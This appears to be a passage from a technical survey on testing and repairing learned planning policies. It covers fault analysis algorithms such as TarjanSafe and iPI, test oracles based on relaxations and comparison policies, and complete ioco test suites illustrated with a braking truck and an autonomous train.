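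Limiting the search to one or two departures from the tested policy made it no faster when the state was a bug, and it found far fewer bugs. An unlimited search can often prove safety quickly by finding a loop that avoids failure. Under a limit, that loop can't include a departure, because the run would repeat the departure forever and exceed the limit. The limited search was usually much faster at ruling out a repair within its limit, but a repair with more departures might still exist.

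In the fault analysis, unlimited TarjanSafe identified at least one fault in 86% of the test cases, and almost always exactly one. The test cases were unsafe runs that the fuzzer had found, so this figure doesn't measure what share of a policy's faults the method finds. An unsafe run may also contain no fault, if it starts in an unsafe state and never reaches a safe one.

### Avoiding exponential search

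In June 2026, Schmalz and Jain published an analysis showing that TarjanSafe's running time can grow exponentially with the number of states when the states form one large cycle. Their example has a starting state, a number of layers with two states each, and a final state that leads back to the start. Each action can lead to either state in the next layer. There are no fail states, so every policy is safe. But because all the states belong to a single cycle, TarjanSafe can't record any of them as safe until it has finished searching from the start, and it searches the same states again each time it reaches them by a new route. With 30 layers, there are only 62 states but more than a billion routes.

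Another method starts from the failures and works backwards. Schmalz and Jain borrowed this algorithm from game theory and call it unsafety propagation. It marks an action as dangerous if any of its outcomes is known to be unsafe, and marks a state as unsafe once all its actions are dangerous. It repeats this until it finds no more unsafe states. For a truck whose brake can still fail, it begins with every state in which d is below 0. It then adds (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), where every action can cause a crash, and then (2, 2). The state (3, 2) stays safe because braking there leads only to safe states.

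Unsafety propagation processes each possible transition only once, so its running time is at worst proportional to the number of transitions. But the number of fail states can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and on the benchmarks the algorithm ran out of memory while still listing them. Schmalz and Jain also tried binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing large sets of states, but the diagrams became too big after a few steps.

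Their own algorithm, iPI (improved policy iteration), avoids both problems. Policy iteration starts with some policy and corrects it until it is good enough. iPI begins with an order of preference among the actions in each state and follows the preferred ones. When an action leads to a state already known to be unsafe, iPI tries the next action, and when none is left, it marks the current state as permanently unsafe. It visits each state at most once per pass. If it comes to a state it has already visited, it provisionally treats that state as safe.

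iPI may need more than one pass, because a state provisionally accepted as safe may turn out to be unsafe after other decisions already rely on it. It then makes another pass, using the results so far. It stops when its policy can't reach any state marked as unsafe, or when the starting state is marked as unsafe. Every unsuccessful pass marks at least one more state as unsafe, so the number of passes can't exceed the number of states.

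In the following table, n is the number of states, m is the number of actions counted over all states, and b is the largest number of outcomes any action has. The best case assumes that a safe policy exists and that the search guesses well.

| Algorithm | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | Size of the smallest safe policy | Exponential in m |
| Unsafety propagation | Number of fail states | b × m |
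| iPI | Size of the smallest safe policy | b × m × n |

The size of a policy here is the number of states it can reach. Schmalz and Jain give the worst case for TarjanSafe as at least 2^m. Their layered example only shows growth of about 2^(m/2), but the practical conclusion is the same. With 30 layers, b × m × n is 7,688, while TarjanSafe has to follow a billion routes.

They then built a benchmark with the same weakness, modelled on the video game Flappy Bird. A bird moves up or down past fixed obstacles, and each move may or may not also carry it to the right. At the right-hand edge it returns to the left, so a safe policy has to keep it flying for ever. iPI's advantage over TarjanSafe grew exponentially with problem size when the bird was in a safe state. The two took about the same time on unsafe states, because TarjanSafe could prove a state unsafe without following all the routes.

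On the benchmarks from the earlier study there was no significant difference, even though Schmalz and Jain had enlarged the problems to as many as 80 variables. iPI decided almost every state within a second. Trying the learned policy's own choices first didn't help either. Trying actions in the order they appear in the model was fastest because it needed no sorting. TarjanSafe's exponential case therefore seems to be uncommon in these benchmarks, but a tester can't easily know in advance whether a new problem contains it, and iPI guards against it with little loss of speed.

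### Repairing the planner and testing it again

Once testers know which decisions are faults, they can try to change them. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues combined fuzzing, fault analysis, repair and verification in a loop. The fuzzer finds unsafe runs, fault analysis identifies the bad decisions in them, and a repair step changes the policy. When the fuzzer and fault analysis find nothing new, a verifier tries to prove the policy safe. If it finds an unsafe run instead, that run goes back to fault analysis.

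The policies in this work are tree ensembles. Each decision tree checks a series of conditions on the state, such as whether the speed is below 2, to reach a leaf that holds a score for each action. The ensemble adds up the scores from all its trees and chooses the action with the highest total. To repair a fault, the program uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest total change to the scores that makes some other action score higher than the faulty one in that state.

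Only the leaves that a faulty state reaches need to change, one in each tree. Changing them also affects other states that reach the same leaves, which can help because similar states often have similar faults. Occasionally, two faulty states reach exactly the same leaves but need different actions, so the program adds a tree that separates them.

The repair guarantees only that the policy will choose a different action in the faulty state, and the new action may also be a fault. The program therefore keeps a list of every fault it has found, and no later repair can reintroduce one. Cascioli and colleagues prove that the loop eventually produces a safe policy if every starting state is safe, the number of states is finite, time and memory are unlimited, and the fuzzer has some chance of generating every possible run.

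The default verifier comes from *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues. Predicate abstraction groups similar states into a simplified model that includes every run the policy could produce and perhaps some that it couldn't. If no run in this model fails, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the verifier refines the grouping and tries again.

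Cascioli and colleagues used 10,000 starting states in the loop and, where the problem was large enough, another 10,000 to evaluate the result. The table shows some of their results before and after the loop. A starting state counts as unsafe if the policy can fail from it.

| Benchmark | Starting states from which the policy can fail | Runs that reach the goal | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga logistics, 5 jigs | 100% → 0% | 69.4% → 100% | Proved safe |
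| Two-way line with icy roads, small | 100% → 0% | 17.2% → 13.8% | Proved safe |
| One-way line with icy roads and parking, large | 99.9% → 21.1% | 46.2% → 46.2% | Timed out |
| Blocksworld, one of two variants | 1.3% → 0% | 91.8% → 37.3% | Timed out |
| Transport | 2.3% → 0% | 0% → 0% | Timed out |
| Following a car | 22.4% → 0% | 77.6% → 100% | Out of memory |

Verification proved the final policy safe on six of the 21 benchmark problems reported. On two others, the loop ran out of time or memory before producing a final policy. On most of the rest, the loop reduced the number of starting states from which the policy could fail, but the verifier ran out of time or memory. A figure of 0% in the table covers only the starting states that were evaluated, so it doesn't prove the policy safe. Where the researchers couldn't follow every possible outcome, they sampled 100 runs per state.

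Changing the leaf scores also fixed faults that the loop had not found. For comparison, the researchers repaired each known fault with a separate tree that changed the policy's decision only in that state. On one large truck benchmark, the policy could originally fail from every starting state. It could still fail from 95.3% of starting states after 11,349 states were repaired individually, but from only 1.2% after the leaf scores were changed.

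Cascioli and colleagues conclude that making the policies safer did not make them worse at reaching the goal, except in blocksworld, where the repaired policy sometimes looped. Their results also show a small drop in reaching the goal on the two-way line with icy roads. Fault analysis ignores the goal, so it counts the repair of the transport policy as an improvement because the policy became safer, even though it never reached its goal before or after the repair.

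Fuzzing was usually enough to find the faults. Leaving out verification affected safety in only one reported case, the small two-way line with icy roads, where the policy could still fail from 29.3% of starting states. But without verification there is no proof that the loop has finished its job, and verification often hit its 12-hour limit. Policies that are easier to verify may help. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Scherer Putrich, Nico Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that formula neural networks often learned competitive policies and were much faster to verify than ordinary networks.

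### What the analysis assumes

The search for a safe alternative needs a model that lists every action and all its possible outcomes. A simulator that only runs forward can show that a planner crashed, but it can't prove that another planner would have been safe under every outcome. Any error in the model carries over to the verdict. If the engineer leaves brake failure out of the model, the analysis finds no faults in the truck's planner, and the loop leaves it unchanged.

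The method also assumes that the planner observes the whole state. Suppose a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van, hidden from the car's sensors. The simulator knows about the pedestrian, and a policy that used this information would slow down in time. The method therefore counts the car's decision to keep its speed as a fault, even though the planner couldn't distinguish this street from an empty one. A fair comparison would restrict the alternative policy to what the planner could observe, but that is a much harder problem.

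Finally, the tested policy has to be memoryless, so that it always makes the same decision in the same state. A planner that remembers earlier events might brake at (3, 2) on one run and keep its speed on another. A fault would then depend on both the truck's state and the planner's memory. An engineer who can read the memory can include it in the state, but this makes the search larger. The safe alternative doesn't need a memory, because the state already contains everything that affects what can happen next.

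### Outcomes that almost never happen

The most serious objection to the framework is that it ignores probability. Cascioli and colleagues mention the risk of being hit by a meteorite while crossing a road. If the model includes meteorites and the only safe policy is to stay at home, the framework counts the decision to cross as a fault. Repairing that fault would make the policy useless, because the agent would never leave home.

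The truck shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose each brake command fails with a probability of one in a million until one has failed. Keeping speed 2 at (3, 2) then leads to a crash about once in 500,000 runs, but it is as much a fault as it would be with a very unreliable brake. The repair is to brake at (3, 2) instead, but if the brake works, the truck stops two cells from the wall and, under the rest of the planner's rule, never moves again. If its job is to deliver something to the wall, the repair prevents a crash in about one of every 500,000 runs but also prevents almost every delivery.

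The definition can also fail to count a bad decision as a fault. At (2, 2), a crash is inevitable if the brake command fails, so the state is unsafe and no decision there can be a fault. But if brake commands fail with probability 0.05, a planner that brakes at (2, 2) will crash in 5% of runs, while one that keeps its speed will crash in every run.

Cascioli and colleagues defend the strict reading for applications where a safe policy exists and safety takes priority over everything else. Every fault must then be removed, however unlikely the bad outcome, because any policy that satisfies the user would have decided differently. Twelve of their 13 kinds of benchmark have a safe policy. The exception involves a truck that may slip past its packages on an icy road. On that benchmark, the loop stopped after the verifier found an unsafe run without a fault, and the final policy could still fail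 from every starting state. Safe policies are probably rare on real roads too, since hardly any journey is safe against every conceivable event.

They suggest allowing a small probability of failure, up to a limit B, and calling a decision a fault if it makes it impossible to stay within that limit. With a brake that fails 5% of the time, keeping speed 2 at (3, 2) leads to a crash in 9.75% of runs at best, so it would be a fault if B were 1% but not if B were 10%. At (2, 2), keeping speed 2 would be a fault if B were 10%, because braking stays within the limit and keeping the speed does not. If B were 1%, it would not count as a fault, because even the best decision there has a crash probability above the limit. To catch such cases, the tester would have to compare the crash probabilities of the available actions directly.

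Cascioli and colleagues expect their repair method to work unchanged with a limit of this kind, but leave the necessary fault analysis and verification to future work. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, have since extended verification of neural policies to probabilistic systems. Their method checks whether a policy as a whole is safe enough. If it isn't, a tester would still need a fault analysis to find the decisions responsible.

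## Test oracles that do not need to solve for safety

TarjanSafe and iPI need a complete model of the planner's surroundings, but for many planners the tester has only a simulator. Even where a model exists, it may be too large to search, which is often why engineers trained a policy. In both cases, testers need an oracle that recognises some avoidable failures from less information. A state may still be a bug when such an oracle reports nothing.

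### Confirming a bug with bounds

In *Debugging a Policy*, the bug-confirmation problem is to decide whether a given state is a bug. Here V^π(s) and V*(s) can be any score, such as plan cost, whether the plan reaches the goal, or whether it avoids a crash. The tester can find or estimate V^π(s) by running the policy, but V*(s) is much harder to find, so the researchers asked whether bounds on it would be enough.

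A pessimistic bound is a value that the best policy is certain to match or beat, and an optimistic bound is one that no policy can beat. Suppose the tested policy takes 20 steps to reach its goal from some state. If the tester knows of a 17-step plan, the state is a bug because the policy wastes at least three steps. If the tester knows only that every plan needs at least 12 steps, the shortest plan might still take 20. An optimistic bound therefore can't confirm a bug, but it can rule one out if the policy's result equals the bound.

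The researchers hoped that comparing two states would make optimistic bounds useful. If a policy's cost rises from one state to another by more than the best possible cost could rise, the policy must be doing something wrong in the second state. However, they proved that a pessimistic bound on the second state alone would confirm any bug found this way. The tester therefore needs a better solution, or other knowledge about the task that implies one exists.

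Looking for a better solution can work well even with a very limited search. One of the oracles in the paper tries every sequence of two actions, letting the tested policy continue after each. The researchers ran it on solvable states from which neural policies for deterministic planning puzzles had failed to reach the goal, so a perfect oracle would have confirmed 100% of them as bugs. This oracle confirmed 97.8% in a transport problem, 65.3% in blocksworld and 19.8% in a problem about visiting every cell of a grid.

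Such an oracle raises no false alarms, because every report comes with a plan that works, but it misses bugs that only a longer detour would reveal. When the truck is at rest six cells from the wall, no choice of two actions makes the planner safe, because the planner speeds up again as soon as it regains control. Three actions are enough if the truck speeds up twice and then brakes.

### Comparing a task with an easier one

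Testers of ordinary software often don't know the correct output for a given input. In metamorphic testing, they change the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the output. For example, a program that finds the shortest route between two towns should not return a longer route after a new road opens. Eniser, Gros and colleagues developed a version of this for learned policies in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022). They compare a policy's performance on a task with its performance on a relaxation, a version of the task that is at least as easy. If the policy does worse on the relaxed task, it has a bug on that task.

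The truck provides an example. From rest at three cells, the planner speeds up once, moves to two cells and starts braking. Even if the brake fails, the truck stops one cell from the wall. From rest at four cells, the planner speeds up twice and reaches speed 2 one cell from the wall, where it crashes if either of the next two brake commands fails. The extra cell cannot make the task harder, because the truck could behave as if the wall were one cell closer. In the worst-case notation,

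V*(4, 0) ≤ V*(3, 0) ≤ V^π(3, 0) = 0, but V^π(4, 0) = 1.

The state (4, 0) is therefore a bug. The planner's own result on the harder task is a pessimistic bound for the easier one, so the tester doesn't have to search for a safe policy.

A tester who makes only one run from each distance will usually miss this bug, because with the earlier failure probability of 0.05 per brake command, about 90% of runs from four cells end safely. Single runs can also raise false alarms. Suppose the truck is already moving at speed 2. The planner brakes at both one and two cells from the wall, which is the best it can do, but it still crashes in 9.75% of runs from one cell and 5% of runs from two. In about 4.5% of comparisons, the run from one cell ends safely and the run from two cells crashes, so the planner appears to do worse with more room although it has made no mistake.

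The tester has to compare worst cases or failure rates instead, and failure rates can reveal more. The planner can crash from a standstill at either five or six cells, so the worst case is the same for both. But the crash rates given earlier, 5% from five cells and 9.75% from six, show that a better policy exists for six.

Rates are harder to compare when the tester has to estimate them. Eniser and colleagues used 50 runs for each estimate, so the estimates from five and six cells would be tied or in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Repeated comparisons create a larger problem, because the oracle compares each test state with up to 500 harder ones and reports a bug as soon as one has a lower estimated failure rate. If the true crash rate were 5% for the test state and 9.75% for all 500 harder states, the oracle would wrongly report a bug about 91% of the time. The researchers leave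 proper confidence bounds to future work. A simple precaution is to repeat any comparison that produced a report, using fresh runs for both states.

They also built a faster oracle that makes one run from each state with the same random seed. If the planner survives the harder task and fails the easier one, some policy would have survived the easier task with that seed. That policy may still be worse overall, just as a driver who takes the safer of two roads can have an accident on a day when the other road was clear. The faster oracle worked well on a simulated moon landing, where 98% of its reports also passed the comparison of estimated failure rates.

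The experiments covered three games. To make a task easier, the researchers removed a car from a highway, lowered the ground beneath a lunar lander or smoothed the terrain in front of a walking robot. The highway game was small enough for them to calculate the right answers, and there the oracle based on failure rates found 553.2 bugs on average, compared with 588.7 for a perfect oracle. In the lunar lander game, at least half of the failures they examined were unavoidable, so an oracle that reported every failure as a bug would have been wrong about at least half of them.

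The method depends on the engineer being right about which task is easier. Removing a car doesn't make the highway game harder, because the other cars keep their lanes and speeds. In real traffic, another driver might move into the gap. The oracle also misses a planner that is equally bad at both tasks. If the truck always sped up, it would crash from every distance, and comparing worst cases would not expose the fault.

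Eniser, Lin and colleagues, in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (2025), adapted the method to rewards, the scores that a policy learns to maximise. They run the policy several times on both tasks, pair the runs, and report a bug only if the run on the easier task scores lower in every pair. With five pairs, two equally rewarding tasks would produce a false alarm about 3% of the time. But this rule is poor at detecting rare crashes. If the score recorded only whether the truck crashed, they would report a bug only if all five runs from four cells ended in a crash, which has a probability below one in 100,000. They also used the bugs as starting points for further training, which clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of six games, slightly reduced it in two more, and had mixed results in the others.

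### Shorter routes for household robots

The same idea can detect wasted effort. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, tested robots that search for objects in simulated homes. They made four kinds of change that should not help an efficient robot:

- sending it towards a different object for the first quarter of the journey;
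- replacing one of its actions halfway through;
- narrowing its field of view;
- changing the lighting or the materials in the rooms.

If the robot finishes in fewer steps after the change, its original route was longer than necessary. In one case, a robot took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when the researchers gave it an intermediate goal.

They tested four neural planners, with 200 pairs of runs for each planner and each kind of change. On average, 31.9% of the pairs exposed an inefficient route, compared with 27.3% for the best of six other methods. Altering the scenery exposed inefficient routes most often, in 37.0% of pairs, and replacing an action least often, in 20.3%. The framework picks the changes that differ most from the original task, for instance by substituting the action least like the planned one. This selection raised the average detection rate by about four percentage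 points.

Each report correctly identifies a route that could have been shorter, because the shorter route would also have worked in the original task. But these percentages don't measure how often the robots made bad decisions, because the robots had to search rooms they had not yet seen. If a robot had no reason to prefer one of two doors, choosing the wrong one was bad luck. A fairer test would repeat the task in many homes and measure whether the same change helps on average.

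The method also can't detect unsafe behaviour. It compares only the number of steps, and it skips a pair of tasks if the robot fails either one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that safety may matter more than efficiency in fields such as healthcare, and that their four relations don't cover safety.

### Using another policy or planner for comparison

Differential testing gives the same input to two or more systems and compares the results. For a planner, the second system only has to do better from the state being tested, and may do much worse from other states.

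Engineers can obtain such systems by saving earlier versions of a policy during training. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) compare the final policy with these versions in classical planning, where every action has a single known outcome. If an earlier version finds a lower-cost plan from some state, that state is a bug. The oracle can also switch between policies within one plan, because an earlier version that never reaches the goal may still handle part of the plan better. These oracles were competitive with the best existing ones, and combining them with those gave the best results. They raise no false alarms, because the better plan is proof of the bug, but they miss any weakness that all the saved versions share.

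*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses a search program instead of a second policy. Its tool, AIProbe, generates varied tasks and runs the agent on each. It also searches for a sequence of actions that completes the task safely, trying actions in the simulator. If the search succeeds where the agent failed, AIProbe reports an agent error. If the task turns out to be impossible, it reports an environment error.

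In one test problem, the agent had to reach a goal on a grid without stepping into pools of lava. It failed 6,815 of 10,000 tasks on average. AIProbe found that all of these tasks were impossible, so the agent had made no errors and a simple count of failures would have been misleading. When the researchers removed the lava from the agent's description of the grid, the agent also failed about 2,138 tasks that were possible.

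AIProbe is less reliable when the search is difficult. It tries sampled sequences of actions up to a maximum depth, so failing to find a plan doesn't prove that none exists. The researchers say they confirm such cases with breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences before longer ones. In a separate comparison on the game Flappy Bird, however, breadth-first search classified only 20 of 10,000 tasks as impossible, while AIProbe's search classified 817 that way. Both ran out of time on most of the tasks. If AIProbe wrongly classifies a task as impossible, it may miss a mistake by the agent.

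The search also assumes that the same actions always have the same result. If used on the truck, it might find a sequence that stops safely because the brake happened to work, and then report an agent error in a run where the brake had failed. Mehta and colleagues' walking robot failed nearly 7,900 of 10,000 tasks. They recognised that they could not say which failures were the agent's fault, because the robot's physics simulator was not fully deterministic.

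Delta, the tool in *Learning from the Test*, tests an agent by comparing it with a second policy, called the challenger. It first searches for safety failures in the agent for two hours and records every run. It then trains the challenger on these recordings by offline reinforcement learning, which needs no further interaction with the environment. Finally, it runs the agent and the challenger from many starting states and reports an "optimality bug" wherever the challenger earns a higher total reward.

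Across five deterministic control tasks, Delta reported about 2,518 such bugs per task on average, 50.2% more than the best competing methods. All the methods used the same challenger as their oracle, so Delta's lead comes from choosing better starting states rather than from more accurate verdicts. The researchers suggest that an agent is probably close to optimal if the challenger can't beat it. The challenger's failure is weak evidence of this, because it learned only from the agent's own runs, which may not include any better behaviour.

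In environments with randomness, Delta runs each policy five times from each starting state. It reports a bug if the challenger's rewards are significantly higher at the 5% level under a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the two sets of rewards by rank. The researchers tried this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with random gusts of wind. Delta reported an average of 87.8 bugs in two hours, compared with 32.4 for the best alternative.

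Some of these reports could be due to chance. With five runs each, two equally good policies will differ significantly about 4.8% of the time. If Delta tested about 1,850 starting states where the policies were equally good, it would produce about 88 false alarms. A tester should report the number of states tested as well as the number of bugs, and retest the reported states with fresh runs.

### Unsafe or only suboptimal

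The methods differ in what their reports mean and in the access they require.

| Oracle | What it detected in the experiments | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-action search | Avoidable failures to reach the goal, or costly plans | A planning model and the policy |
| Relaxation with failure rates | Avoidable crashes | A simulator that can start in any state, and a known way to make tasks easier |
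| Relaxation with rewards | Low reward | The same, plus the reward function |
| Changes to household tasks | Unnecessarily long routes | A simulator with adjustable homes and sensors |
| Saved policies | Costly plans | A planning model and earlier versions of the policy |
| AIProbe | Avoidable crashes and other failed tasks | A deterministic simulator |
| Delta | Low reward | A simulator, the reward function and recorded runs |

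None of these oracles requires access to the tested planner's internal workings, but the tester must be able to run the planner from chosen states.

A report of low reward can still help make an agent safer. The Delta team retrained each agent on the runs in which the challenger had done better, then searched for safety failures again. The number of failures fell from 154.4 to 106.2 on the ordinary version of Hopper, and from 1,183.6 to 265.0 on Acrobot, where a failure only meant that the agent took too long to swing a pendulum to a target height. But an agent can also earn a higher reward by taking more risks. If the truck earned points for speed, a challenger that braked later might score higher on average and crash more often.

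The tester can look for unsafe behaviour directly by replacing the reward with a score of 1 for a crash and 0 for a safe run. Even a useless policy then provides a valid comparison, because a truck that never moves does not crash, so every crash in a run that begins from a standstill was avoidable. The drawback is that crashes are often rare. With five runs per policy, Delta's test would need at least three crashes to report the truck's planner at four cells. At a crash rate of 9.75%, five runs would produce that many less than 1% of the time.

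## Hidden state and the limits of testing from outside

The comparisons described so far start the planner in a situation the tester chooses. For a planner without memory, that fixes everything that can influence its next decision. If the planner remembers earlier events, the tester can still choose where the truck starts but not what the planner remembers. The tester sees only inputs and outputs from outside, so two runs that look identical up to a certain moment may continue differently because the planner's memory differs.

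### What a trace reveals about the internal state

A tester who has a model of the system can keep a list of the internal states it might be in. Let B(σ) be the set of internal states compatible with the trace σ. Before the test begins, B contains every state in which the system could start. Each time the tester sends an input a and sees an output o, the set changes:

B(σ followed by a/o) contains every state s′ that the system can move to from some state s in B(σ) while responding to a with o.

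If one state remains, the tester knows the internal state. If none remains, the system doesn't match the model.

Suppose a tester can see the truck's distance and speed but not whether its brake is sound. An unreliable brake can fail only once in a run, so the brake is always in one of three states: sound, can fail, or has failed. At the start, the set of possible states is {sound, can fail}. The truck begins at rest three cells from the wall, speeds up once and then brakes. If the speed stays at 1, the set becomes {has failed}, and the tester knows that the brake is unreliable but will work for the rest of the run. If the speed drops to 0, the set is still {sound, can fail}, because either kind of brake could have produced that result.

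One failed command therefore shows that the brake is unreliable, but no finite number of successes can prove it sound, because an unreliable brake may happen to work every time it is tested. Each success only makes it less likely that the brake is unreliable. If the tester starts from even odds and an unreliable brake fails with probability 0.05 per command, 60 successes in a row lower the probability that the brake is unreliable to about 4%.

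The set of possible states can also grow, so that watching the truck for longer leaves the tester knowing less about its brake. A truck at rest two cells from the wall keeps receiving brake commands, which have no effect. If the one failure can happen on one of these commands, nobody will see it, so the tester has to add "has failed" to the set.

This uncertainty affects the earlier fault analysis, in which keeping speed 2 at three cells from the wall was a fault only if the brake could fail. As long as both conditions are in the set, the tester cannot tell whether the planner made a mistake there.

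### Input-output conformance

Usually the tester has no model of how the planner works inside, only a specification of how it should behave. Input-output conformance, or ioco, is a definition of correctness for this situation, and the probabilistic theory of Gerhold and Stoelinga is an extension of it. Simao and Petrenko (2014), in *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco*, define it as follows:

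An implementation P conforms to a specification S if, for every trace σ of S, out(P after σ) ⊆ out(S after σ).

Here "S after σ" means the specification states compatible with σ, and "out" lists every output possible in any of them. The tester can calculate the right-hand side from the specification alone. The tester doesn't need to calculate the left-hand side or see the planner's memory, because each output that appears when the planner runs is a member of the left-hand set. If an observed output is missing from the specification's list, the planner does not conform.

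Testers treat silence as an output, which they call quiescence and write as δ. Otherwise a planner that froze whenever it detected an obstacle would conform to every specification, because it would never produce a forbidden output. Bonifacio and Moura (2019), in *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems*, point out that a tester cannot know whether a silent system is slow, has timed out or will never respond. In practice the tester waits for a fixed time and then records δ, so a planner that answers just after the limit looks the same as one that has stopped.

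Because the specification has its own states, whether it allows an output depends on the trace before it. For example, a specification might allow one failed brake command per run. If no command has failed yet, the speed may or may not drop at the next one. Once a command has failed, the only specification state compatible with the trace is one in which the failure has already happened, so the speed must drop at the next command. A truck whose brake fails twice in one run therefore does not conform, even though either failure alone would have been acceptable.

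Conformance leaves a good deal unchecked. It lets an implementation do less than the specification allows. If the planner may either go or brake on a clear road, a planner that always brakes conforms but never reaches its destination. Conformance also ignores how often each behaviour occurs, as does Gerhold and Stoelinga's output verdict. And because the definition covers only traces of the specification, a planner may do anything after an input that the specification doesn't mention. For example, if the specification doesn't say what should follow a "road closed" message, any response conforms. Simao and Petrenko avoid this gap by requiring that a specification accept every input wherever it accepts any.

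### A planner with four internal states

The definition of ioco covers every trace of the specification, and there are usually infinitely many. The best-known method of generating tests for ioco randomly chooses at each step whether to send an input, wait for an output or stop. Every fault has some chance of being found, but Simao and Petrenko point out that nothing indicates when the tester has run enough tests.

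A complete test suite is a finite set of tests such that every conforming system passes them all and every non-conforming system in a stated class fails at least one. Testers usually define this class by assuming a state bound m, the largest number of distinct internal states that the system might have.

A small example shows why the bound matters. At each step the planner receives one of two inputs, "clear" or "obstacle". The specification is to go on clear and brake on obstacle. It needs only one state, because the right answer never depends on the past. The planner under test has a counter that it should not have:

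| Internal state | Response to "clear" | Response to "obstacle" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | Go, move to 1 | Brake, return to 0 |
| 1 | Go, move to 2 | Brake, return to 0 |
| 2 | Go, move to 3 | Brake, return to 0 |
| 3 | Go, stay in 3 | Go, return to 0 |

After three clear inputs, the planner is in state 3, and it drives on if the next input is an obstacle. A tester who tries all 8 sequences of three inputs will see only correct answers. Of the 16 sequences of four inputs, the only one that fails is three clears followed by an obstacle.

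Ordinary driving would reveal this planner's fault almost immediately, since most obstacles appear after a long clear stretch. But it would pass many short simulated tests that each begin just before the obstacle comes into view.

Tests of four inputs are enough to expose a wrong answer in any planner with at most four states. More generally, the tester can reach each state of an m-state planner within m − 1 inputs, because a shortest route never passes through the same state twice, and one more input exposes a wrong answer there. With k possible inputs, the suite consists of all k^m sequences of length m. If the tests are no longer than that, the tester can't leave any out, because for every sequence there is a planner with m states that goes wrong within m inputs on that sequence and no other. Longer tests can replace some of them, but at least k^(m−1) tests are still needed, because a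 planner can use one of its states to behave correctly forever after the first departure from the sequence that would make it fail, and only a test that begins with that sequence will catch it.

| State bound m | Sequences with 2 inputs | The same, each run 29 times | Sequences with 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 58 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 464 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 29,696 | 10 billion |
| 20 | About 1 million | About 30 million | 10²⁰ |

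The 29 repetitions are for a planner that doesn't always make its mistake. If the wrong output appears in only 10% of the runs in which an obstacle follows three clears, running that sequence once will probably miss it, and the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The tester doesn't know which of the sixteen sequences is the bad one, so each needs 29 runs. The full suite then has a 95% chance of catching a planner that goes wrong at least 10% of the time on one of the sequences, and a lower chance of catching rarer mistakes, so passing it no longer proves that the planner is free of them.

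No finite suite is complete for planners of every size. A planner with five states that drives on after four clears would pass all sixteen sequences. Bonifacio and Moura (2015) prove in *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* that, for any suite, there is a number of implementation states beyond which it cannot be complete, and that this number depends on the size of the suite and of the specification. A tester who calls a suite complete is therefore relying on a claim about the inside of the system that the tests cannot confirm.

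### The W-method and the H-method

The right answer often depends on earlier inputs, and then the specification needs more states. Suppose a planner that has braked for an obstacle must, as a precaution, brake again at the next clear, and may go only at the one after. The specification then has two states, "moving" and "waiting". An obstacle always leads to waiting and a clear always leads to moving, but the planner answers a clear with "go" if it was moving and with "brake" if it was waiting.

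The classical way to build a complete suite is the W-method of Chow and Vasilevskii. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe its tests as sequences with three parts:

- The opening inputs come from a state cover, a set of sequences that reaches every state of the specification. Here it contains the empty sequence, which leaves the planner moving, and a single obstacle, which leaves it waiting.
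- The middle inputs are all sequences of up to e + 1 inputs, where e is the number of states by which the implementation may exceed the specification.
- The closing inputs come from a characterisation set, which contains enough sequences to tell any two states apart by their outputs. Here a single clear is enough, since the planner goes if it was moving and brakes if it was waiting.

If the planner has no extra states, e is 0. After removing tests that are only the beginning of longer ones, three remain. The inputs clear, clear should produce go, go; obstacle, clear, clear should produce brake, brake, go; and obstacle, obstacle, clear should produce brake, brake, brake. Any two-state planner that gives these answers must always follow the specification. The answers show that an obstacle moves it from its starting state to the other one, so the tests reach both states, and they also check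 where each input leads from each state.

If the planner may have one extra state, the number of tests rises from 3 to 6, and with two extra states to 12. In general, each extra state multiplies the number of tests by about k, the number of inputs. The W-method produces the sixteen sequences for the four-state planner when the specification has one state and the implementation has up to three more.

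The H-method gives the same guarantee as the W-method with fewer tests. The W-method adds the whole characterisation set everywhere, whereas the H-method adds a distinguishing sequence for a pair of states only where the tests already in the suite don't separate them. The newer SPYH-method produces still smaller suites, but in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) prefer the H-method because an engineer can easily follow why it includes each test. That matters for a safety-critical product, because a certifier also has to trust the program that generates the tests.

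### Complete suites for an autonomous train

*Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) applies the H-method to the controller of an autonomous freight train. The controller receives permission to drive up to a certain point on the track and must stop there. It brakes for obstacles, keeps to the speed limit, and slows down when its position sensors become unreliable. Its only outputs are to accelerate, coast or brake.

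The inputs include positions and speeds, which can take infinitely many values, so a tester cannot try them all. Eder and colleagues divide the inputs into 28 classes, one for each combination of true and false that some input can satisfy across the model's conditions, such as "an obstacle is present" or "the speed is above the maximum". With each class treated as a single input, the controller becomes a machine with 28 inputs, three outputs and six states. The H-method then produces about 600 tests, and the tester runs them using one concrete value from each class. In one test, a stationary train must not accelerate until it receives permission to drive to a point 10,000 metres away, and then it must start to accelerate.

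Each test has at most four steps: up to two to reach a state, one to try an input there, and one to identify the state that follows. The suite has only 600 tests because it assumes there are no extra states. Allowing for one extra state could multiply that number by up to 28, to almost 17,000, and allowing for two could raise it to about 470,000.

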